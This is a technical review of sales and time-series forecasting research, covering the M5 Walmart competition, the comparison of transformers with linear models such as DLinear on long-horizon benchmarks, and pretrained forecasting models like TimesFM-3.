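Combining forecasts has the most consistent record of any approach in these comparisons. Combinations have done well in every M competition, although one discussant called them "non-starters" when Makridakis and Hibon presented an early comparison in 1979. The deep ensemble depended on combination as much as the statistical pair did. The 2022 study used plain medians, and its forecasts might have been more accurate with a learned combination. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets and found that methods that learned how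 to combine did significantly better than simple aggregation. M4's runner-up had also learned how to combine its forecasts, most of which were statistical.

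## M5: daily sales at Walmart

Few of the M3 and M4 series recorded a company's sales, and entrants had no data on prices or promotions. M5, which ran from March to June 2020, used daily unit sales from Walmart and included prices and a calendar of events. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that machine-learning methods, mostly gradient-boosted trees, took the top places. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best statistical benchmark overall, but only 3.4% lower for sales of a single product in a single store.

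### The data and the score

The data cover 3,049 foods, household goods and hobby items in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from January 2011 to June 2016. Each product in each store is one series, so the lowest level has 30,490 series. The organisers also summed these in eleven ways, for example by product across all stores, or by department within each store. The highest level is a single series for total sales, and the twelve levels together contain 42,840 series.

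Entrants submitted 28-day forecasts only for each product in each store, and the organisers summed these to get the forecasts for every other level. Entrants received as covariates the calendar, named events such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter, each product's average weekly price in each store, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with SNAP, a US food assistance programme.

The competition took place on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. For the first three months, a public leaderboard scored submissions on the four weeks up to 22 May 2016. The organisers then released the sales for those weeks, and the final ranking depended on the following four weeks, for which teams got no feedback.

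The score was a weighted RMSSE. The organisers scaled each series by the plain naive forecast's errors since the product's first sale, then averaged over the series:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{l=1}^{12}\;\sum_{i \in \text{level } l} w_i \,\text{RMSSE}_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of series $i$ in its level's dollar sales over the last 28 training days. Every level counts for one twelfth. The single series for total sales therefore has as much influence on the score as all 30,490 product-store series together.

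The organisers squared the errors because so many products sell only occasionally. Suppose a product sells nothing on six days out of ten and two units on each of the other four, so average demand is 0.8 units a day. The mean absolute error is 0.8 for a forecast of zero and 0.96 for a forecast of 0.8, so predicting that the product never sells would score better than predicting the correct average. With mean squared error, the correct average scores better, at 0.96 compared with 1.6 for a forecast of zero.

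### The benchmark and the teams that beat it

Exponential smoothing was the most accurate of the organisers' 24 benchmark methods, and it used no prices or events. Software picked a model from the exponential smoothing family for each product-store series, and the organisers added up the resulting forecasts to get those for higher levels. This method scored 0.671, compared with 0.847 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.752 for the naive forecast, which repeated one Sunday's sales for four weeks.

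Four of the benchmarks were machine-learning methods, and all four did worse than the seasonal naive forecast. The two global ones, a small neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), scored 0.961 and 1.065. Their inputs were 14 days of sales and two summary figures per series, without prices or a calendar. Training across series was not enough to make these models accurate, as with the pooled regression in the 2022 study of M3.

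Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the naive forecast, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast and 415, or 7.5%, beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. Only five teams beat that benchmark by more than 20%. Most teams made a single submission and many never updated their forecasts for the final period, so the 92.5% that did not beat the benchmark are not all failures of machine learning. Some teams also chose badly among their own forecasts. If each team's best submission had counted, 12.2% would have beaten the benchmark.

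### The winning entry

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, won by averaging forecasts from LightGBM models. The models used past sales, prices, events, SNAP days, the calendar and labels for the product, store, department and category.

Im trained a separate model for each store (10 models), each category within a store (30), and each department within a store (70). A department model learns from fewer series than a store model, but those series have more in common. Grouping the series this way is a compromise between a local model for each series and one global model for all of them.

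Each of these 110 models came in two versions. The recursive version reuses its own forecasts as past sales, so it always has recent values, but an error in the third day's forecast feeds into every later one. The direct version uses only sales already known when the forecast is made. In Im's tests on the last four 28-day periods, the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so Im kept both. For a packet of biscuits in a Texas store, the final forecast was the plain average of six forecasts, from both versions of the store, category and department models.

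The models minimised the Tweedie loss, which many other entrants also used. For actual sales $y$ and a forecast $\mu$, it is

$$L(y,\mu) = -\frac{y\,\mu^{1-p}}{1-p} + \frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p}, \qquad 1<p<2.$$

The underlying distribution gives some probability to exactly zero sales and has a long tail of high values, which suits slow-moving products. The slope of the loss with respect to the forecast $\mu$ is $(\mu-y)/\mu^{p}$, where $y$ is actual sales. The slope of the squared error is proportional to $\mu-y$, so on average both losses are lowest when the forecast equals mean demand. Dividing by $\mu^p$ keeps big sellers, whose errors are large in units, from dominating training.

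The fourth- and fifth-place entries also used LightGBM. Masanori Miyahara, in fourth, trained a separate direct model for each week of the horizon in each store. Alan Lahoud, in fifth, rescaled his forecasts so that their average for each department in each store matched its average sales over the previous 28 days.

### Neural networks in second and third place

Matthias Anderer, who came second, used both kinds of model. LightGBM models for each store forecast the individual products from calendar and price information, without past sales. N-BEATS, the network that had beaten the M4 winner's score, forecast the five highest levels. Anderer then multiplied the LightGBM forecasts by several alternative factors, so that their totals followed the trend in the N-BEATS forecasts, and averaged the results.

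This worked very well for the totals. Among the top 50 entries, Anderer's had the lowest error for states, categories, categories within states, and departments. At the three lowest levels, its error was nearly the highest of the 50, and for products summed over all stores, its error of 1.023 was higher than the benchmark's 1.012.

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong came third using only neural networks. They averaged the forecasts of 43 LSTM networks of the DeepAR type, which were snapshots of 12 models at different stages of training. An ordinary DeepAR network trains only on actual past sales, but Jeon and Seong also used simulated sales so that training would match the conditions of forecasting. They used about 100 inputs and tested their models on fourteen 28-day periods, while the winner tested on four such periods.

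Their deep learning entry did best on forecasts for individual products, where the runner-up did worst. It had the lowest error of the top 50 entries for products across all stores and for products within a state. For single products in single stores, the level at which shops order, its error was 0.875, equal to the best entry to three decimals and 4.4% below the benchmark. The tree-based model that won the competition overall had a slightly higher error at that level, 0.884.

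An entry that combined trees and neural networks finished in the gold-medal range in both the accuracy competition and a parallel competition on forecasting uncertainty (*Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, 2023).

### Why trees did so well

In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) write that the success of tree-based methods surprised them, because they had considered deep learning the best approach for data like these. Most of them worked at Amazon, where DeepAR was developed. Their main explanation is that LightGBM works reliably as a black box. None of the top entrants reported changing its code, so the entrants could spend their time on inputs, settings and averaging.

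Several practical differences contributed to this. Multiplying an input by a constant doesn't change a tree's forecasts, whereas networks need careful scaling. LightGBM came with the Tweedie loss built in, while Jeon and Seong had to add it to DeepAR themselves. LightGBM also handles missing values and labels such as store names, and it trains quickly, so an entrant can try many ideas. Even an entry with few hand-made inputs came 59th.

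DeepAR was much less convenient because its accuracy on the M5 data was poor with its default probability distribution. Switching to the negative binomial distribution, which is used for counts, improved accuracy greatly, but an entrant would have had to know to do this.

All this explains why trees were the easier choice in a contest lasting a few months. It is weaker evidence that trees can extract more from sales data than networks can, especially as two of the top three entries used networks. Far more entrants also used trees, which alone would put more of them near the top. The organisers wrote that all 50 leading entries used machine learning, but they obtained descriptions of only 17.

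Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, argues that little is known about why and when such methods beat exponential smoothing. The same algorithm could beat the benchmarks by a wide margin in one entry and lose to them in another. The entries differed in many ways at once, so the competition results alone can't separate the effects of components such as pooling and averaging. Bojer recommends removing one component at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls.

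### The gain at each level

The errors that Makridakis and colleagues list for each level give the following gains over exponential smoothing:

| Level | Series | Benchmark error | Winner's error | Winner's gain | Average gain, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 39.7% | 31.0% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31.0% | 23.5% |
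| Category | 3 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42.1% | 33.2% |
| Department | 7 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| State and category | 9 | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32.4% | 24.8% |
| State and department | 21 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 27.5% | 20.1% |
| Store and category | 30 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25.3% | 18.8% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21.3% | 15.3% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4.1% | 2.9% |
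| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| All levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22.4% | |

The winner's gain drops sharply between the ninth and tenth rows, where the series change from groups of products to individual products. For a department in one store, which combines over 400 products on average, the gain is 21.3%. Adding up a single product's sales across all ten stores hardly helps, since the gain is still only 4.5%.

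The first nine levels contain only 154 series, but they account for about 94% of the winner's overall improvement. That improvement would have been much smaller if the organisers had weighted all series equally.

No entry was best at every level. Makridakis and colleagues averaged five entries that had each been best at one or more levels, and this average had an error 2.0% below the winner's. They could identify those five only after seeing the results, but the finding fits the earlier competitions, where combinations also did well.

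### What explains the fall

The most basic reason is noise, which dominates the daily sales of one product in one store but partly cancels when sales are added together. Errors that many products share, such as a missed weekly cycle or holiday, matter far more in these totals.

The benchmarks show that the weekly cycle matters much more for total sales than for individual series. The error of the seasonal naive forecast was 72% lower than that of the plain naive forecast for total sales, but only 6% lower for single products in single stores.

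Events and SNAP days follow the same pattern. The organisers ran exponential smoothing on total sales with and without these two covariates. Including them reduced the error by 25.5% for total sales but increased it by 0.2% at the product-store level. The comparison probably understates the covariates' value for single products, because both versions divided the total among products by recent sales shares. A SNAP day therefore raised the forecasts for toys and bread by the same percentage.

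Some of the winner's lead in the upper rows of the table thus comes from information the benchmark didn't have. Exponential smoothing with the two covariates had an error of 0.350 for total sales, and the winner's error was still 43% lower. Prices, pooling, flexible functions and averaging could all have contributed to this remaining gap.

Entrants also had little reason to concentrate on slow sellers, since the score favoured totals and products with high revenue. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the methods on every series and averaged the ranks with equal weight, the winner came 13th among the 50 and the runner-up 47th, and the benchmark was ahead of nine of the 50, including the runner-up. Different incentives might have produced larger gains on individual products, but probably not dramatically larger ones, since even the best of the 50 entries at the product-store level gained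 only 4.4%.

### What this means for ordering stock

A store orders each product separately, so its replenishment depends mainly on the bottom row of the table. If the benchmark typically missed a product's daily sales by 10 units, the winner would have missed them by about 9.7. Warehouses also order product by product, and the gains for products within a state or across the chain are nearly as small. The large gains help with decisions about totals, such as a chain's financial plan.

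The M5 score is also only loosely related to what a store needs, because it measures errors on each of 28 days separately, whereas an order typically has to cover total demand over several days. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared a tuned LightGBM model with their own neural network on M5. The network carries a summary of each product's state forward under the planned prices and promotions. For daily sales, averaged over all twelve levels and four test periods, the errors were similar, at 0.697 for LightGBM and 0.709 for the network. For sales summed over the 28 days, LightGBM's error was 0.953 and the network's was 0.598. A small bias that hardly matters on any one day can build up over four weeks, so a ranking on daily errors may not hold for orders that cover longer periods.

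To set a safety stock, a store also needs to know how high demand might go, which a forecast of the mean doesn't show. The parallel M5 competition scored quantile forecasts with the pinball loss. Tree-based methods won there too, but the sixth-placed entry was the most accurate at the product-store level, where forecasts are closest to a stocking decision. That entry, described in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021), used a statistical model from the same tradition as exponential smoothing.

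Walmart did not release holding costs or the cost of lost sales, so the organisers couldn't convert any of these gains into money.

### A retest at the product-store level

Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) argue in *Wielding Occam's razor* that large retailers should be slower to adopt complex methods. One of their tests used the 28,298 M5 product-store series with more than two years of data. They made 13 forecasts of 28 days each, moving the starting date forward by 28 days each time, to cover a full year.

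They compared automatic exponential smoothing with an ensemble of LightGBM models similar to Im's. They also tried a reduced version of exponential smoothing that chooses among four model types instead of six:

| Method | RMSSE | Computing time per series |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM ensemble | 0.717 | 0.710 seconds |
| Exponential smoothing, six models | 0.713 | 0.603 seconds |
| Exponential smoothing, four models | 0.714 | 0.416 seconds |

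The winner's 3.4% lead had disappeared, and exponential smoothing was ahead by about half a percent. Petropoulos and colleagues give four possible reasons. They left out the recursive models, which hadn't noticeably improved accuracy in preliminary tests, and used different software for exponential smoothing. They also weighted all series equally instead of by sales, and tested 13 periods instead of one.

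The test was probably somewhat unfavourable to LightGBM for two further reasons. The inputs they list for it don't include prices, which the winner had used. They also excluded series with less than two years of data, the products for which learning from other series should help most. Their result is good evidence that a few simple models can match a pooled tree ensemble on established products, but it doesn't show that these models would match the full winning entry.

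All three scores are close to 0.71, the best possible RMSSE for sales that vary independently from one day to the next around a constant average. This suggests that for a typical product in one store, a good estimate of average sales already captures most of what can be predicted. However, an average over so many different series could be close to 0.71 for other reasons.

Computing costs are a weaker argument for simplicity. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that a billion product-store forecasts cost $9,850 per round with LightGBM and $5,800 with the reduced exponential smoothing. With weekly forecasts, the simpler method would save about $210,600 a year. That is very little for a company of Walmart's size, and a small reduction in stock or lost sales could easily outweigh it.

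The number of test periods matters because the ranking of two models can change from one period to the next. Iyer and Dabbeeru's LightGBM model was slightly ahead of their network over four periods between November 2015 and February 2016. The network was ahead over the next three, with an average error of 0.595 against 0.618, but LightGBM was better in the last of those, at 0.551 against 0.643. M5 based its final ranking on a single 28-day period, so small differences between the leading entries mean little. A plain average of the two models' forecasts was better than either model in each of the multi-period tests.

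### Other retailers

M5 covers ten stores of one American chain. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared characteristics of the M5 series with those of two grocery retailers, Corporación Favorita in Ecuador and a large Greek supermarket chain, and found only minor differences. The M5 results are therefore unlikely to depend on peculiarities in Walmart's sales patterns, at least among large grocery chains. However, the study didn't test whether the same methods would win on the other retailers' data, and it provides no evidence about fashion shops or spare-parts dealers.

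LightGBM also won an earlier Kaggle competition on sales at Favorita. When Iyer and Dabbeeru applied the LightGBM settings they had tuned on M5 to Favorita, the error was 0.450, compared with 0.448 for settings tuned for Favorita. Across nine data sets from four retailers, neither LightGBM nor the network was consistently ahead, and averaging their forecasts was usually the safest choice.

Changes in the product range are harder to handle. M5 didn't test them, since entrants trained on the same series they had to forecast. Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the M5 products out of training and then gave the models those products' recent sales. LightGBM's forecasts added up to 84% of actual sales, compared with 104% for the network. Most of the problem came from LightGBM's reliance on the product label, which was uninformative for products left out of training. Without the label, its forecasts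 added up to 97% of actual sales and its accuracy matched the network's, but it became slightly less accurate on the products it was trained on.

Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* that M5 was the first M competition to favour machine learning so clearly, after four decades of results that supported simple methods. It was also the first with prices, events and thousands of related series, which machine learning methods need in order to do well. A retailer with similar data has good reason to try them for its totals. For individual products, it should first check whether these methods beat exponential smoothing on its own sales over many periods.

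## Transformers against a linear model on long horizons

The top three M5 teams used trees, N-BEATS and LSTM networks. Researchers developing forecasting transformers have mostly tested them on a different benchmark, a small set of public data with forecasts up to 720 steps ahead. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that a one-layer linear model could beat the best transformers of the time on these data. Newer transformers then regained the lead, but most of it disappeared when Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tuned all the models the same way.

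### The benchmark

| Data | Series | Interval | Longest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: consumption of individual clients | 321 | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Traffic: road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Weather: measurements in Germany | 21 | 10 minutes | 5 days |
| Exchange: exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 1 day | 720 days |
| ILI: influenza-like illness in the United States | 7 | 1 week | 60 weeks |
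| ETTh1 and ETTh2: electricity transformers | 7 each | 1 hour | 30 days |
| ETTm1 and ETTm2: the same transformers | 7 each | 15 minutes | 7.5 days |

ETT stands for electricity transformer temperature, where "transformer" means the electrical equipment. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected the data in two Chinese counties for *Informer*, the paper that set the pattern for this kind of test. Each ETT dataset covers two years of oil temperature and six measures of electrical load.

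A model reads a window of recent values and forecasts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps (24 to 60 for the illness data), then the window slides forward. The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE) on standardised data, so a constant forecast of the average scores about 1 if the series keeps the same average and spread. Improvements look larger than in M5 because M5's score uses a square root and this one doesn't. A 10% lower MSE corresponds to a root mean squared error (RMSE) about 5% lower.

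### What Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer changed

Attention requires a lot of computation over long windows. A standard transformer also forecasts one step at a time, which is slow and lets early errors affect later steps.

Informer computes full attention only for the steps where it seems to matter. For each step's query, it samples match scores and subtracts their average from the highest. A small difference means the query matches everything about equally, so attention would return roughly a plain average. Informer keeps roughly the top $5\ln L$ queries from a window of $L$ steps, or 33 out of 720. It also halves the sequence length between layers and outputs the whole horizon at once.

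Autoformer (2021) compares stretches of a series instead of single points. It looks for time shifts, such as 24 hours, at which the series resembles itself, and combines the stretches that line up. Forecasters had usually separated trend from season before fitting a model, but Autoformer does this repeatedly inside the network, as *Two Steps Forward and One Behind* (2023) explains. FEDformer (2022) keeps that decomposition and applies attention to a random selection of the series' frequencies. A few frequencies often describe a series well, and the computation grows only in proportion to the window's length.

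### DLinear

Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the reported progress had little to do with attention. The non-transformer methods in the earlier comparisons forecast one step at a time, while the new transformers forecast the whole horizon directly. So they built the simplest direct model they could.

DLinear first smooths the window with a 25-step moving average, which gives the trend $m$. Subtracting the trend from the window $x$ leaves the remainder. One linear layer then turns each part into a forecast, and the model adds the two:

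$$\hat y = W_1\,m + W_2\,(x-m).$$

Each matrix has one row for every future step and one column for every past step. If the window covers two weeks of hourly consumption, the forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow is a weighted sum of the 336 hourly values, and training can give extra weight to 6 p.m. yesterday and 6 p.m. a week earlier. All the series in a data set share the same weights, so DLinear is a global model, closely related to the pooled linear regressions that Montero-Manso and Hyndman found competitive.

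The moving average is itself a weighted sum, so a single linear layer could produce any forecast that DLinear can. The split only affects which weights training finds. It made no difference on Electricity, but for exchange rates 720 days ahead, DLinear's MSE was 0.643, compared with 0.964 for the plain linear layer.

FEDformer was generally the strongest of the five transformers in the comparison. Averaging the published errors over the four horizons gives:

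| Data | Last value repeated | FEDformer | DLinear | DLinear compared with FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.612 | 0.214 | 0.166 | −22% |
| Traffic | 2.770 | 0.610 | 0.434 | −29% |
| Weather | 0.353 | 0.309 | 0.246 | −20% |
| Exchange | 0.344 | 0.519 | 0.297 | −43% |
| ILI | 6.546 | 2.847 | 2.169 | −24% |
| ETTh1 | 1.321 | 0.440 | 0.423 | −4% |
| ETTh2 | 0.536 | 0.434 | 0.431 | −1% |
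| ETTm1 | 1.269 | 0.448 | 0.357 | −20% |
| ETTm2 | 0.385 | 0.305 | 0.267 | −12% |

The transformers' weakest result was on exchange rates, where repeating the last value beat all of them. This baseline also roughly tied with DLinear up to 336 days ahead.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the linear models won "in all cases" depends on choosing the best of three linear models each time. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, FEDformer's error of 0.463 was well below DLinear's 0.605, and only NLinear's was lower, at 0.394. NLinear subtracts the last observed value from the window, applies one linear layer and adds the value back, which helps when the level of a series has shifted since the training period.

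### Longer history and shuffled input

The comparison was uneven in input length, with the linear models receiving 336 past steps and the transformers 96. Zeng and colleagues justified this by saying linear models underfit with short windows and transformers tend to overfit with long ones. In their tests with windows of 24 to 720 steps, the linear models improved considerably as the window grew, while the transformers mostly stayed level or got worse.

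Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who introduced a new transformer in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, checked this by running three older transformers with six window lengths and keeping the best result. FEDformer's average error fell only from 0.610 to 0.604 on Traffic and from 0.214 to 0.207 on Electricity, so DLinear's error would still have been much lower on both.

DLinear loses this lead, though, when all models use short windows. *Enhancing Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Global Temporal Retrieval* (2026) lists DLinear's errors with 96 past steps as 0.625 on Traffic and 0.212 on Electricity, about the same as FEDformer's. DLinear therefore seems to have won on these two data sets because it could use a longer history. The weekly cycle is a likely reason. A window of 96 hours covers four days, so a forecast for Monday may have no earlier Monday to draw on, whereas 336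 hours cover two full weeks.

Another test shuffled the order of the values in the input window. If a model relies on their order, its error should rise:

| | Exchange | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear layer | +27.3% | +81.1% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | +73.3% |
| Autoformer | +0.1% | +56.9% |
| Informer | −0.1% | +2.0% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that transformers preserve order poorly. This is convincing for Informer, but on ETTh1, where the daily pattern is clear, FEDformer relied on order almost as much as the linear layer did. On exchange rates, the most useful information is which value came last. Shuffling the input hides this, but the transformers' errors hardly changed, so they apparently weren't using it. That would explain why their forecasts were less accurate than repeating the last value.

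The researchers also simplified Informer in stages. Its error on ETTh1 at 96 steps was 0.865. Replacing attention with linear layers reduced the error to 0.613, then removing most of the other components reduced it to 0.454, and a single linear layer reached 0.400. Attention designed to reduce computation didn't save time at this scale either. With 96 past steps and 720 future ones, Informer took 49.3 milliseconds per forecast and FEDformer took 40.5, compared with 26.8 for an ordinary transformer that output the whole horizon at once and 0.4 for DLinear.

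### PatchTST and iTransformer

Nie and colleagues' model, PatchTST, keeps ordinary attention but changes its input. It cuts the window into overlapping patches of 16 steps, each starting 8 steps after the previous one, so attention compares 42 patches instead of 336 single values. It also runs each series through the network separately. Earlier transformers combined the values of all series at each time step into one vector, so the network processed 862 road sensors together. PatchTST uses the same weights for every sensor, as DLinear does, but forecasts each sensor only from that sensor's history. The model rescales each window to mean zero and standard deviation one before processing it, and reverses the rescaling at the end.

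Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST with DLinear but left out NLinear, which had already done better on several of the data sets. These are the average errors with all three included, at the default window of 336 steps:

| Data | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.162 |
| Traffic | 0.434 | 0.433 | 0.396 |
| Weather | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| ILI | 2.169 | 1.731 | 1.539 |
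| ETTh1 | 0.423 | 0.413 | 0.417 |
| ETTh2 | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.331 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.352 |
| ETTm2 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.258 |

PatchTST is clearly more accurate than the better linear model on the Traffic, Weather and illness data, and roughly level with it on the ETT data. The paper doesn't include a test on exchange rates.

Most of the improvement over older transformers came from handling each series separately. For Traffic at 96 steps, the full model's error was 0.367. Removing the patches raised it to 0.397, while keeping the patches but mixing the series raised it to 0.595, slightly worse than FEDformer's 0.576. The patches mainly sped up training, cutting the time on Traffic from 10,040 seconds to 464.

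iTransformer, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, feeds in the data the other way round. It turns the whole history of one series into a single input, and attention then compares series with each other instead of comparing moments in time. This should help where one series contains information about another, as with neighbouring road sensors. In the 2026 comparison with 96 past steps, iTransformer's error on Traffic was 0.428, compared with 0.481 for PatchTST and 0.625 for DLinear. But DLinear reached 0.434 once it had 336 steps, so a comparison that fixes the window at 96 greatly exaggerates iTransformer's lead over it.

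Attention may not be essential to iTransformer's success either. *Data Augmentation in Time Series Forecasting through Inverted Framework* (2025) applied the same rearrangement to two models without attention, one of them an ordinary feed-forward network, and both improved on three benchmarks.

### Equal tuning and no consistent winner

By 2024, almost every new model in this literature performed best in the paper that introduced it. Brigato and colleagues counted how often each model had the lowest MSE in its own paper. PatchTST did so 87.5% of the time, and TimeXer, a transformer that attends both to patches and to other series, did so 85.7% of the time. iTransformer's share was 33.3%, but it rose to 71.4% when its developers merged the four ETT sets into one average.

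They then ran their own comparison of DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeXer and TimeMixer (a network without attention) on 14 data sets, including seven from the older benchmark. They gave each model 40 tuning trials, with window lengths from 96 to 512 among the options, and trained each final version three times. In all, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

None of the five models was consistently best. Their average ranks on MSE ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, with DLinear last; equally good models would each average 3. On Electricity, DLinear's error of 0.162 was lower than PatchTST's 0.164, iTransformer's 0.166 and TimeXer's 0.170. TimeMixer's published errors for Electricity are identical to those for ETTm2 to four decimals, which looks like a copying mistake. On Weather, PatchTST was about 8% better than DLinear.

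A simple average over the data sets makes iTransformer appear far ahead, at 0.570 compared with 0.712 for TimeXer and 0.797 for DLinear. Nearly all of this lead comes from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings. Without it, iTransformer scores 0.48, TimeXer 0.49 and DLinear 0.51. The ranking also depends on the choice of horizons. In a test on six data sets, leaving out the 336-step forecasts put DLinear first, leaving out the 720-step forecasts put iTransformer first, and leaving out either of the shorter horizons put TimeXer first.

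To show how easily a new winner can appear, Brigato and colleagues combined iTransformer and PatchTST into a model called iPatch. It had the best average rank of the six models, but a Friedman test, which checks whether differences in rank exceed what chance would produce, gave a p-value of 0.95. They claim that iPatch is significantly better than iTransformer because it won on 11 of 14 data sets, with a p-value of 0.05. This is weak evidence, since six models make 15 pairs and one such result could easily occur by chance. Fourteen data sets can't prove that the models are equally accurate, but any general advantage must be small compared with the effect of tuning, which alone reduced DLinear's error on Weather at 96 steps by 15%.

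Brigato and colleagues found PatchTST ahead of DLinear both on exchange rates, which lack a clear pattern, and on pedestrian counts, which have one. This result doesn't support the suggestion in earlier benchmark studies that transformers suit data with clear patterns and linear models suit data without them, though two data sets can't settle the matter. An expanded version of the paper, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), raised the number of models to eight and reached the same conclusion.

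### The same benchmark in 2026

Researchers still use these data. *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* (October 2026) reports an average MSE of 0.329 on the four ETT sets for its new model, against 0.335 for the runner-up, 0.343 for PatchTST and 0.351 for iTransformer. None of these competitors is a linear model, and the paper took their errors from another paper. NLinear's 2022 results average 0.345 on the same data and horizons. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, but on these figures the new model's MSE is less than 5% below that of a linear model from four years earlier, a difference of a little over 2% in RMSE.

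Practice has improved in some ways. Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, criticised the habit of giving all models 96 past steps. *Dual-Context Analog Retrieval for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) chooses the input length separately for each setting, explains that a single length wouldn't be neutral, and reports the variation over three runs. But it too leaves out a linear model, comparing its own model with six neural networks.

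*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that small improvements in MSE on fixed data have become the goal, when they should be a way to assess forecasts. *ReNF*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, criticizes an overemphasis on complex architectures and proposes generating and combining several forecasts instead, an approach that also worked in the M competitions.

### How much this says about product demand

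Electricity is the only one of these data sets that records customers' demand directly, so the benchmark is more relevant to a utility than to a shop. Even for a utility, 321 clients from 2012 to 2014 are a narrow basis for conclusions. The four ETT sets make up almost half of the benchmark but come from only two electrical transformers, so a model that happens to suit them wins on several data sets at once.

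The benchmark series are also far longer than most products' sales histories. Electricity has 26,304 hourly values per client, while two years of daily sales give 730. A model with a 336-day window and a 28-day horizon needs 364 consecutive values for one training example, so a product introduced six months ago couldn't supply any. With weekly sales, 336 steps would be about six and a half years. DLinear won on Traffic and Electricity because it could use a long window, but that ability would be of little use in forecasting a product with a short history.

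Traffic and electricity use also follow the clock and calendar closely, which suits linear models. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that a linear layer learns periodic patterns well but does poorly when signals are irregular or the series have different periods. Sales of a single product may have a weak weekly pattern, many zeros and sudden jumps during promotions. The benchmark doesn't include prices or promotions, so it can't show which model would use them best.

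The largest gap in this research, for a comparison with statistical methods, is the lack of good classical baselines. Zeng and colleagues included a forecast that repeats the last value, but the obvious baseline for hourly electricity consumption is a daily or weekly seasonal naive forecast. Brigato and colleagues included no classical method in their comparison.

Zhou and colleagues tested ARIMA only for forecasting one variable at a time, and some of the results look wrong. On ETTh2 its MSE was 3.55 at 24 steps and 2.75 at 336, although forecasts normally get worse further ahead. The mean absolute error at 24 steps was only 0.445, so a few very inaccurate forecasts must have caused most of the squared error. Informer's MSE of 0.093 in the same test is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with a well-fitted ARIMA model. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a large language model to forecasting,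 included automatic versions of ARIMA, ETS and Theta and reports beating them in every case. But standard ETS handles only one seasonal cycle, so it is at a disadvantage on hourly data with both daily and weekly cycles, which it wouldn't be on weekly or monthly sales.

The forecasts also differ from those a shop needs. A store that reorders bread every two days has no use for a forecast 720 days ahead, and an MSE averaged over the whole horizon can hide poor accuracy in the first few steps. The MSE doesn't assess the quantile forecasts used to set safety stock either.

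## Pretrained forecasting models on public benchmarks

DLinear and PatchTST need training on each dataset before they can forecast it. Foundation models are pretrained on many other series, so they can forecast a dataset without this step (zero-shot forecasting). In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models on 100 forecasting tasks. The best, Amazon's Chronos-2, had 27% less error than an automatic ARIMA procedure and 15% less than the better of two tree-based methods. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such margins, because the models may have trained on the test data and the baselines may be weak.

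### How TimesFM-3 forecasts an unseen series

Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. It is a transformer with 330 million parameters, and its training data contained more than a trillion time points, some real and some synthetic, as Jain and Sen explain in *TimesFM-3* (2026). For the rye bread, a forecast would work like this:

1. The manager supplies two years of daily sales, about 620 values. Other series can accompany them, such as sales of baguettes, past customer numbers, or a promotion calendar that extends into the coming weeks.
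2. The program cuts each series into patches of 32 steps, so the sales history becomes about 20 patches. It also rescales each series, usually by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With a mean of 34 loaves and a standard deviation of 10, a Saturday with 49 loaves becomes 1.5.
3. The network turns each patch into a vector. It joins each patch of the promotion calendar to later ones, so that the vector also describes coming promotions.
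4. The vectors pass through layers that alternate between two kinds of attention. One kind compares a patch with earlier patches of the same series, which can pick up the weekly cycle. The other compares all the series at the same point in time, which can connect a promotion with a jump in sales.
5. The program appends patches for the coming weeks. Sales are blank in these patches, but the promotion calendar is filled in. The network fills in all the blanks in a single pass.
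6. For each future day, the output is nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

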